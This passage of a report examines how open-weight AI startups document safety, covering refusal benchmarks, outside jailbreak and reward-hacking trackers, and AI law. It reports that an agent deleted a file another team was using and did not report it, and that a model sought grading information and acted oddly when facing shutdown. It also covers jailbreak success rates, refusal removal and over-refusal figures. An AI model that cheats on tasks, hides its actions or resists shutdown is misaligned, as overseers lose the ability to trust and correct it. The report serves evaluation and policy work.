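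Meta's findings on refusals don't apply at all to Deep Cogito's models. Meta's tests of a Llama chat model measure behavior that Meta added after producing the base version. Deep Cogito started from the base version, so its models never had those refusals. Any refusals they have come mostly from Deep Cogito's own training, which it describes as optimizing for coding, science, following instructions and "general helpfulness".

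Startups that begin with a chat model face a different problem, because further training can weaken the model's existing refusals. Reflection found a small drop of this kind in 2026 when it merged Beam's safety training with Beam's other skills. It detected the drop only because it ran the same tests before and after the merge. Someone deliberately removing refusals can weaken them far more, as the military study of gpt-oss-20b showed the same year.

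The European Open Source AI Index found that DeepSeek, whose model Cogito v2.1 is built on, had documented its pretraining data only as 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text. Neither company's customers can tell from this description whether anyone removed dangerous material.

The company that last changed the weights before publishing them should do the new tests, because only it has the finished model while the release can still be stopped. The original developer may not know that the new version exists, and users get it only after release.

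Running the same tests on the original and retrained models would be most informative. The difference between the scores would show what the retraining added, and Deep Cogito would need that difference to make a marginal-risk argument. Original developers could make this easier by using public tests and publishing scores for their base models as well as their chat models. A bank that retrains a model for its own staff only needs to check the behavior that matters for that use.

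### The case for short documents

Both companies had limited resources when they released these models. VentureBeat reports that Arcee's small team pretrained Trinity Large in 33 days and that the company staked its survival on the effort. Deep Cogito, also with a small team, developed its v1 models in about 75 days. It puts the total cost of training its first eight models at under $3.5 million, including data and more than a thousand experiments. A trial with human participants or a 150-page safety report would have been out of proportion to these budgets.

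The models were also not the strongest available. Trinity-Large-Preview scored higher than Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick on two of the four benchmarks in its card and lower on the other two. On GPQA Diamond, Trinity-Large-Thinking scored below all four competitors in its card, three of which were Chinese open models. Deep Cogito described its largest v2 model as roughly level with the latest open models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Plausibly, none of these releases gave attackers much they didn't already have.

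Many of the intended customers are businesses that will add their own safeguards. A bank, for example, may want to set its own rules about what an assistant can discuss, and will probably put a filter in front of any model it uses. Built-in refusals could interfere with those rules. Longer release documents from Arcee also would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights.

These reasons justify a short document, but not one that omits safety. The easiest useful safety tests to run are automated and public, and Arcee already had the staff and software to run a dozen benchmarks on Base. Deep Cogito repeated some of its capability tests many times, including 32 repeats of each AIME problem for v2.1. Adding a standard refusal benchmark and a few hundred questions on hazardous knowledge would have taken little work by comparison.

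A company also needs evidence to argue that its model is too limited to pose serious risks. Neither Arcee nor Deep Cogito makes that argument in the documents for these releases. General benchmark scores support it only weakly, as Beam's uneven biology results showed.

Business customers arguably need this information more than anyone. A company choosing a filter has to know which harmful requests the model already refuses. If the developer doesn't publish this, every customer has to run the same tests separately, and small customers will probably skip them. Anyone can also download the weights for free, including people who don't intend to add safeguards.

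A small budget is also a temporary excuse, since both companies raised large new funding rounds in 2026. For the models they had already released, a reasonable minimum would have been a page listing a few hazard scores, a refusal rate and what the company did not test. If a company had tested nothing, saying so would still have helped customers by telling them they had to do the testing themselves. Arcee included a warning of this kind for Base and TrueBase, and could have written one for Preview and Thinking at no cost.

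## Why does Nous Research count most refusals as failures?

Nous Research counts most refusals as failures because it believes a model should follow its user and have few restrictions of its own. On most prompts in its test, RefusalBench, a model earns credit for answering rather than refusing. Nous publishes refusal scores for its Hermes models, which Arcee and Deep Cogito did not do for theirs.

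### "Aligned to you"

Nous Research says its mission is to advance human rights and freedoms through open models, and it supports the models' "unrestricted availability and use". When it released Hermes 3 in 2024, it called the model "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable". It complained that many closed models refuse simple questions and impose an authority's morality on their users.

Nous calls its alternative "neutrally aligned". TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, a summary of an interview with chief executive Jeffrey Quesnelle, explains that the end user should decide a model's values and personality. Users do this mainly through the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. In its model cards, Nous shortens the idea to "aligned to you".

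Nous lists RefusalBench under "Alignment" in its results, and a model raises its score on the benchmark mainly by refusing fewer requests. Most AI developers, though, would expect an aligned model to refuse some requests.

### What the Hermes documents cover

Nous released Hermes 4 in August 2025 in three sizes. It built the two larger models, with 405 and 70 billion parameters, on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 14-billion-parameter model on Alibaba's Qwen3 (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Hermes 4 Technical Report*). According to their model cards, the largest and smallest started from base versions, so, like Deep Cogito's models, they never had the refusals that Meta and Alibaba trained into their chat models.

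The report gives engineering details, including the roughly 5 million training examples, the software that generated them and the computing time for each model. It also describes a fault in the 14-billion-parameter model, which often reasoned until it ran out of space. Nous removed duplicates and incomplete or badly formatted passages from its source texts, but the main text doesn't mention filtering out dangerous material. The main text also has no section on safety, misuse or intended use, and includes no evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

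Neither of Nous Research's model cards, *Hermes 4 14B* and *Hermes-4-405B*, has a section on risks or limitations. The two cards have almost the same text, with instructions for running the model and connecting it to tools. Hugging Face counted 196,347 downloads of the 14-billion-parameter model in one month, so many people may have relied on its card.

Hermes 4.3, a later model with 36 billion parameters, is built on a base model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* is mostly about training the model on computers spread across the internet. It cites the RefusalBench result as evidence that the model is "aligned to the user's values" and mentions no safety tests.

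The Hermes 4 report comes closest to discussing safety in its chapter on behavior. Teknium and colleagues gave several models prompts that included a simulated user in distress, adversarial role-play and political analysis. They criticize most of the models for "policy rigidity", meaning prioritizing their developer's rules even when a prompt was clearly fictional. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for example, often added reminders that they were AI, while Hermes 4 more often stayed in character.

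Novelists and game designers will want a model that stays in character, but role-play is also a common way to get harmful answers from models, including Inkling. The main text of the Hermes report praises staying in character without measuring how often it leads to harmful answers.

### How RefusalBench works

Nous started with requests that leading models usually refuse and sorted them into 32 categories. Its staff then wrote 166 prompts by hand, about five per category. Models from large labs are almost certain to score low on these prompts, because Nous chose categories that those models usually refuse.

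Each model responds to every prompt, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reply is a refusal. It doesn't judge whether an answer is correct or useful, so a confident but nonsensical reply to a chemistry question still counts as an answer. Sonnet 4 is also one of the models compared, so it judges its own replies. Any bias is probably small, since refusals are usually easy to recognize, but the main text includes no comparison of Sonnet 4's judgements with human ones.

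In 29 categories, answering counts as correct. Nous reverses the scoring in the other three, where the model should refuse:

- "minor specific harm", which probably means harm to children
- exploitation and human trafficking
- suicide and self-harm

None of these categories concerns weapons or cyberattacks. The main text does not list the other 29, but if any of them covers those subjects, a model gains points by helping.

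If every prompt counts equally, the score for one run is

100 × (ordinary prompts answered + reversed prompts refused) / 166.

Nous publishes the average of five runs. Under its scoring formula, a model that refused everything should still score about 9, because refusing is the correct response to the reversed prompts. Yet OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored only 4.79. The reversed categories may contain fewer prompts than average, or gpt-oss-20b may have answered people in distress with supportive advice that the judge did not count as refusing. Nous may also have left the reversal out of the published scores, since its card for Hermes 4.3 labels the same figures "% of Questions Answered".

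Outsiders may be able to settle this, because Nous publishes the models' full replies along with the scores.

### The published scores

These are results from August 2025 for models that Nous tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4, 14 billion parameters | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4, 70 billion | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion | 57.1 | 43.2 |
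| Qwen3, 14 billion | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| Cogito, 405 billion | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Cogito, 70 billion | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Among the models with a single score, Grok 4 came closest to Hermes, scoring 51.3. DeepSeek V3 scored 28.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.2, Llama 3.1 405B 21.7, GPT-4o 17.7, Claude Opus 4.1 15.4, GPT-5 11.3 and gpt-oss-120b 5.6.

Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7, the largest Cogito model in the table scored 15.4, and the largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1. All three come from the same Llama generation, so most of the difference must come from what each company did after pretraining. Deep Cogito's training evidently produced a model that refuses at least as readily as Meta's, information the company left out of its own announcements.

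Hermes 4 is less permissive than its reputation suggests. Its largest version gave the reply Nous wanted on only about 95 of the 166 prompts, although VentureBeat described Hermes 4 as designed to respond to nearly any request. VentureBeat also found that Nous Chat, the company's public chatbot, would not help make methamphetamine, and Nous replied that the chatbot ran Hermes 3 without modifications. Nous generates much of its training data with other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1 for Hermes 4, and some of those models' refusals may have carried over to Hermes.

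The newest Hermes figures are for Hermes 4.3, which scored 74.6% without reasoning and 72.3% with it, according to genevaquant's *Hermes 4.3 36B*, a copy of the Nous model card. Nous calls the 74.6% a record and gives its previous best as 59.5%, but it had already reported 74.3% for the smallest Hermes 4. The improvement is therefore 0.3 points rather than the claimed 15. The record also excludes "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited to remove refusals.

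### One set of answers, two scores

To see how much the scoring matters, suppose a test has 20 prompts. Ten sound alarming but are harmless, such as a request for a villain's speech. Eight are harmful, such as a request for a message to trick pensioners out of their savings. The last two ask for help with self-harm.

Under scoring like RefusalBench's, a model should answer the first 18 prompts and refuse the last two. A conventional refusal benchmark would use only the ten harmful and self-harm prompts and give a point for each refusal. All four models below refuse both self-harm prompts.

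| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered | RefusalBench-style score | Conventional refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 20% |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 60% | 100% |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 10% | 100% |
| D | 2 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 60% | 20% |

Model A's answers get a perfect score on one scale and a terrible one on the other. The conventional score has its own flaw, since it rates the useless model C as highly as model B.

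Model B helps honest users and refuses the fraudster, while Model D does nearly the reverse. Their RefusalBench-style scores are equal, so a single total cannot distinguish them. Tests such as XSTest and FORTRESS avoid this problem by scoring harmless and harmful prompts separately.

### The case for fewer refusals

Excessive refusal is a real problem. In an unrelated biology benchmark, also called *RefusalBench*, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3% to 91%. The worst of these models would be nearly useless to a biologist doing legitimate work. The best, xAI's Grok 4.20, reliably refused dangerous requests and still answered almost all harmless ones. These results support making refusals more precise more strongly than they support removing them.

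People also disagree about what a model should refuse. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) note that users may want different refusal rates for different kinds of request. A crime novelist and a primary school need different settings, and it isn't obvious that a company in California should choose for both. The researchers still consider appropriate refusals a key part of a safe model, so their point supports making refusals adjustable.

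Nous also makes a political argument. According to TWiT's summary, Quesnelle worries less about rogue superintelligence than about a tiny elite controlling what billions of people see and hear. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) argues that leading labs share a similar worldview, so AI agents built on their models could all fail in the same way, and that models with different outlooks would reduce this risk.

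However, Arete-27B does not fit easily with user control, because Nous chose the model's values. It took a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and trained it to "reinforce Western values". Nous argues that anyone with the weights can choose different values.

Another argument is that refusals achieve little in open models because users can remove them. Tommy Shaughnessy, an investor in Nous, told his followers that an open model that refuses all requests is pointless, VentureBeat reported. But removal doesn't always work well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested a common method on four open reasoning models and found that it worked less reliably than on models that don't reason, and that it noticeably reduced the reasoning models' abilities. Users avoid both problems with a model that Nous has already trained to comply.

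This argument also weakens the one from autonomy. The easier refusals are to remove, the less they restrict a user who objects to them.

### The objections

The argument for user autonomy is strongest when the user bears the consequences. An adult who asks for blunt medical information or violent fiction is mostly making a choice about his own life, but someone who asks for a message to defraud pensioners is trying to harm other people, who have no control over the system prompt.

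It is also unclear whether "you" in "aligned to you" means the developer or the user. In most products, the developer writes the system prompt, and the user never sees it. Nous trained Hermes 3 to follow both system and user instructions exactly. If a dishonest company instructs such a model to keep lonely customers talking and sell them things, a model that complies works against those customers.

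Vulnerable users need more protection than the three reversed categories give them. RefusalBench consists of prompts that the developer expects models to refuse, but a user with delusions or an eating disorder may never make such a request. Harm can build up over a long conversation in which the model agrees too readily. Nous ran its simulation of a distressed user, but the main text doesn't report whether Hermes 4's replies were safe for that user. Counting a refusal as the right reply to a suicidal user is also crude, because a flat refusal can leave someone without help.

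Nous did address this kind of harm in one respect. Teknium and colleagues tried a system prompt that told models not to flatter the user. Most models only became less polite, but Hermes 4 also changed its reasoning. This helps only if someone writes such a prompt, and the people most at risk from a flattering model are unlikely to write one.

Permissive defaults matter little to a skilled attacker, but they make casual misuse easier. A teenager who wants to harass a classmate probably won't retrain a model, so a refusal may be enough to stop him. RefusalBench cannot show how much harm such defaults cause, because it measures only whether models comply with requests.

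### Testing a model that rarely refuses

Nous could test what its models can do without changing its philosophy. Dangerous-capability tests work best on a helpful-only variant, a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, and Nous has already done much of the work of making one. Its testers would still have to deal with the remaining refusals, but they would have less left to do than OpenAI or Thinking Machines Lab did.

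Adding the multiple-choice chemistry test that Reflection used would also have been a small job compared with the work Nous did on Hermes 4. Nous spent about 89,000 hours of processor time on high-end NVIDIA chips to train the three models, and it ran each of them through well over a dozen benchmarks. For the competition mathematics tests, it sampled 64 answers to every problem. VentureBeat reported that Nous had raised $65 million earlier in 2025, so Nous had more money than Arcee did when Arcee trained Trinity Large.

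Nous can also design a careful test of a model's behavior, as it did for Arete. The company wrote 803 prompts on subjects such as surveillance and freedom of expression, and listed two to four facts that a good answer to each should include. Whenever a judge model found that an answer adopted the Chinese government's line, it had to quote the exact words. Nous checked the judge against human grades on 25 prompts and revised its instructions three times. The share of answers adopting the government's line fell from 22% for the original Qwen model to 0.9% for Arete. Nous released the prompts and grading scripts. Training that reduces political refusals could also weaken other refusals, but it is unconfirmed whether the company tested Arete for misuse.

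Capability results could even help Nous's case. Its largest Hermes 4 model scored 70.6% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 78.1% for DeepSeek's already available R1. If Hermes also trailed existing models on biology and hacking tests, Nous could argue that its willingness to answer adds little risk. If Hermes did well, users and defenders would want to know, and a company that values transparency has good reason to tell them.

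The philosophy may explain why Nous has no published threshold for withholding a model, since a company committed to "unrestricted availability" has little use for a result that would stop a release. But the philosophy doesn't explain why Nous published no dangerous-capability scores with Hermes, because Arcee and Deep Cogito also left them out without holding such a philosophy.

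## What have outside testers found?

Outside testers have filled few of the gaps in the startups' documents. Confirmed safety results from an outside source exist for only three of the five companies, and rival startups produced two of the three sets.

| Company | Confirmed outside results | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling's biology scores and refusal rate | Reflection, mostly with SecureBio's tests |
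| Reflection AI | Beam's hacking results, published in Reflection's own report | Irregular |
| Deep Cogito | How often two Cogito models answered sensitive prompts | Nous Research |
| Arcee AI | None from a credible tester | None confirmed |
| Nous Research | None | None confirmed |

Two public trackers could soon change this. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behavior, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis each launched one on December 1, 2026. As of December 5, it is unconfirmed whether either includes a model from the five companies.

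### What rivals found

Reflection's report on Beam contains the only confirmed outside scores for Inkling on dangerous-capability tests. Reflection competes with Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines Lab, so it has an interest in the results, but it may also publish results the developer left out. The scores are consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's claim that Inkling added little to what open models could already do.

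Reflection's refusal results fit less well with Thinking Machines Lab's report that its outside testers did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. In Reflection's comparison, Inkling's safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of the typical open model, but they were weaker than those of the best ones. Inkling refused far fewer high-risk biology prompts than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model released almost a year earlier. Thinking Machines based its claim to have the strongest safeguards among the open models it compared on a different test, FORTRESS, which covers many subjects besides biology.

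Deep Cogito published no safety claims to check, and Nous's results cannot show whether Cogito models refuse the right requests.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the test items itself and keeps them private, so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident.

Two of the benchmarks test whether jailbreaks can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Some jailbreaks use a single message and others a conversation. The score is the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. A third benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one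 scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Model | Weights | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
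| Four open models | Open | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 16.6% to 44.1% |

Faisal does not name the four open models, so Inkling or Beam could be among them. Closed models can also do badly. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A reward-hacking score for Beam would be especially useful, because Beam looked for answers and grading information in Reflection's own tests. But an average over 25 scenarios can hide the kind of behavior Reflection found when Beam faced a shutdown. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as one that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps readers tell these two patterns apart. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

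The clearest result for a large company's open model comes from a public contest that Gray Swan held from November 16 to 27. In it, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models whose names they did not know, and about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Attempts succeeded most often against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%) and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%). These rates can't be compared with the chemical and biological scores because the contest used different attacks.

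A low rate per attempt offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 91% at Nemotron's rate and 6% at GPT-6.1 Terra's. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and some goals are harder than others, but the calculation shows how quickly small rates add up. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to Faisal.

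Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it tests. It funds its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private tests to developers. Gray Swan also tested Beam before release and is developing 12 more benchmarks with NVIDIA. However, it published a contest result in which NVIDIA's model came last, which is some evidence that these ties have not softened its results.

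### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five tests:

- FORTRESS-AA, based on the FORTRESS test in Inkling's model card
- CyberSecEval-AA, on cybersecurity
- Iris Safety-AA, which appears to be based on Reflection's own test suite
- OR-Bench-AA, on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the firm's own test of whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques

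The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons, cyberattacks, child abuse and self-harm. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is more a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context.

A model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. If R is the first share, C the second and w the weight on refusals, a simple version would be

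score = wR + (1 − w)C, with w above one half.

The choice of weight can decide which model ranks higher. The scores below apply this formula, with example weights, to the FORTRESS results reported in Inkling's model card. They are not results from the index.

| Weight on refusals | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| Two thirds | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| Three quarters | 82.5 | 85.8 |

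Inkling answers far more harmless requests, while Fable 5 refuses more harmful ones. Fable 5 has the higher weighted average once refusals of harmful requests count for more than about 69% of the score. A buyer who cares about only one measure would do better to look at it separately. A simple weighted average is also flawed when refusals count for a lot, because a useless model that refused everything would score 75 if they made up three quarters of the score.

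The index includes Iris, which Reflection used during training, so Beam may have an advantage on that part. Artificial Analysis describes four of Iris's five tests as public, which suggests that Reflection had kept its promise to release the suite.

Reflection and Nous Research also supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with the index. Nous's support is surprising, because the index rewards models for refusing requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and Nous's own benchmark does not. Nous's Hermes models would probably lose points on those requests.

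Artificial Analysis runs open models itself, without separate safety filters, and tests closed models through their developers' own services. The results reflect what a determined attacker would face. They are less informative for a bank that plans to put a filter in front of Beam, because the filter could make the bank's system much safer than the model tested alone.

### Nonprofit, academic and government tests

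SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested what GLM-5.2, a model that Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection used for comparison, can do and what it refuses to do. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

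This supports the startups' marginal-risk arguments, because anyone could already download a strong model that refused none of these tasks. It also suggests the baseline in those arguments may be dangerous.

FAR.AI, one of the four organizations that tested Inkling before release, also runs a public leaderboard of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers four closed models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. The measure would need to change for open-weight models, because one person can pay to remove a model's refusals and then share the altered copy for free.

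In a pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested how AI models respond to requests for help preparing attacks. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Whether the pilot included any of the five companies' models is unconfirmed.

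Academic work on open models also tends to lag behind releases. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (November 2025) examined attacks spread over several messages and found that some open models were more vulnerable to them, while safety-oriented designs such as Google's Gemma 3 were more balanced. It predates the release of Trinity Large, Inkling and Beam. It is unconfirmed whether any academic paper from 2026 tests these models for safety.

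Neither the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation nor the UK AI Security Institute has a confirmed public evaluation of any model from the five companies. Such evaluations would be most valuable for weapons risks, where government experts can draw on classified knowledge.

### A weak test of Trinity

The only outside safety score found for Trinity comes from Failure First, which sells AI safety services. It reports that 36.7% of its attacks on Trinity-Large-Preview succeeded, or 11 of 30 prompts. With a sample this small, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 54%.

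Failure First also gives the model's size as 24 billion parameters, whereas Trinity Large has 400 billion, of which 13 billion are active. This may be a typing error, but it raises doubt about which model the company tested.

Failure First's conclusion is even less well supported. It treats the result as consistent with its finding that fine-tuning by third parties "universally eliminates safety", but Arcee trained Trinity from scratch rather than retraining someone else's model. Most of the attacks also failed, which does not suggest that safety had been eliminated. Arcee could settle the matter by publishing its own refusal rate from a larger public test.

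### The limits of testing after release

The two December trackers came out four and a half months after Inkling's weights, six weeks after Beam's and more than a year after Hermes 4, too late to affect those releases. Developers can have outsiders try a model before release. Thinking Machines let people use early versions of Inkling 2 Small in the coding tool OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha. The trial was meant to test how well the model coded, but a company could gather evidence about misuse the same way while it still controls the weights.

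Most public tests also measure refusals rather than capability. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, use the term "safety gap" for the extra dangerous capability that appears when someone removes a model's safeguards. If D is a model's score on a test of dangerous capability, then

safety gap = D(safeguards removed) − D(safeguards intact).

Suppose safeguards lower one model's score from 60% to 10%, a gap of 50 points, and another's from 60% to 58%, a gap of 2. The first would look much safer in an ordinary test, but both are equally dangerous when used by someone who can remove refusals. A small gap is reassuring only if the score without safeguards is also low. Thinking Machines Lab reported a small gap for Inkling but published neither score. Outsiders could measure both scores for any of the five companies' models, because they have the weights.

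Refusal tests that grade only the final answer can also miss harmful text in a model's written reasoning. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and found cases in which a model refused in its answer but included the forbidden material in its reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, so the same problem could affect Trinity-Large-Thinking and Hermes 4, which also write out their reasoning before they answer.

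Testers also need to specify exactly what they tested. A company that hosts an open model may add filters or a system prompt, so a test of its service can make the downloaded weights look safer than they are. Compressed copies of the weights may also behave differently. The name "Trinity Large" is itself ambiguous, because Arcee published four versions with very different training.

Researchers who download a model's weights can examine its internal workings, which is a large advantage over testing a closed model. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are by doing this. One group found that it could remove refusals by changing a single direction in a model's internal activity, and another found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. In August 2026 the company began offering grants of up to $50,000 each for safety research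 on open models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). The grants are credits for Tinker, its own fine-tuning service, so researchers who use them to study Inkling will depend partly on the company whose model they are testing.

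## Does the law require these startups to publish more?

No American safety law in force appears to cover any model the five companies have released. California's law, the main one, applies only to models trained with more compute than any of these seems to have used. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, and Inkling and Beam are both close to it. A company whose model crosses it must test the model for severe risks and report to a regulator, but can keep much of that information private.

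### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a "frontier model", which is a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

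| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer, revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Statement of how far outside evaluators were involved | No | Yes |
| Published safety framework, reviewed every year | No | Yes |
| Reports to the state on critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
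| Ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None concerns dangerous capabilities. A model card can serve as the report, and Thinking Machines Lab's card for Inkling already includes most of these items. A startup that crossed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold would therefore have to publish almost nothing new about safety.

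Large developers' duties are much closer to the checklist for open-weight releases. As ZwillGen (2025) explains, these companies must publish a framework, update it annually and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. The framework must include thresholds for when a model could pose such a risk. But the law requires summaries, not scores, and doesn't require testing with refusals removed. A large company could arguably comply by publishing a few paragraphs like those in Inkling's card.

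SB 53 also covers only extreme harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A chatbot that responds badly to suicidal users falls outside this definition.

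Open models have no exemption, since making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it.

A separate California law covers training data rather than safety tests, and it has no compute threshold. According to the official digest of SB 53, the law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including when they substantially modify an existing system. It can therefore apply to Deep Cogito and Nous Research as well as to companies that train from scratch. The brief training data document that Willison found uninformative is probably Thinking Machines Lab's response to this law. As of December 5, 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the other four companies have posted one.

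### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California's law, it has two tiers and places the heavier duties on large frontier developers (Davis Polk).

The thresholds match too. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same figure of 10²⁶ operations, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same $500 million in revenue. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so a company in San Francisco could easily fall under it.

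New York could still require more detail than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the final act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules.

The change from the original bill matters most for startups with a lot of money and few sales. The original defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month renting computing power, so it would pass that spending threshold in less than a month. Under the final version, Reflection could train a frontier model and still owe only the lighter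 duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Neither version covers Beam, which is below the compute threshold.

A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't override a state law by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. As of December 5, 2026, it is unconfirmed whether a court has blocked either state's law or Congress has overridden them. Overriding them would affect the largest labs more than the five startups, because the laws require almost nothing of the startups today.

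### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository can count as offering it. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the act set August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them with fines. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as Cogito v1, into compliance.

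The EU AI Act partly exempts open models unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
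| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption depends on the licence. Apache 2.0, the licence for Inkling, Beam and Trinity Large, should qualify. Cogito v1's licence probably would not, because it has a limit of 700 million monthly users, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users.

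A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute used. Thinking Machines Lab could begin such an argument with Inkling's card, where it reports that the model is well below frontier capabilities in tests for loss of control. To persuade a regulator, it would presumably have to provide the scores it has not published.

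The act does not require companies to publish these evaluations. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. The code asks them to send the regulator a detailed safety report and to publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A startup could therefore meet every EU requirement and publish only a short model card.

As of December 5, 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any of the five companies has signed the code or notified the Commission about a model. Thinking Machines Lab seems to have had the EU in mind when it wrote Inkling's card. Headings such as "Legal name of the model provider", "Methods of distribution" and "Curation methodologies" closely follow the code's documentation form, though a company can use the form without signing the code.

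### Estimating the training compute

Training compute can be estimated with a simple formula:

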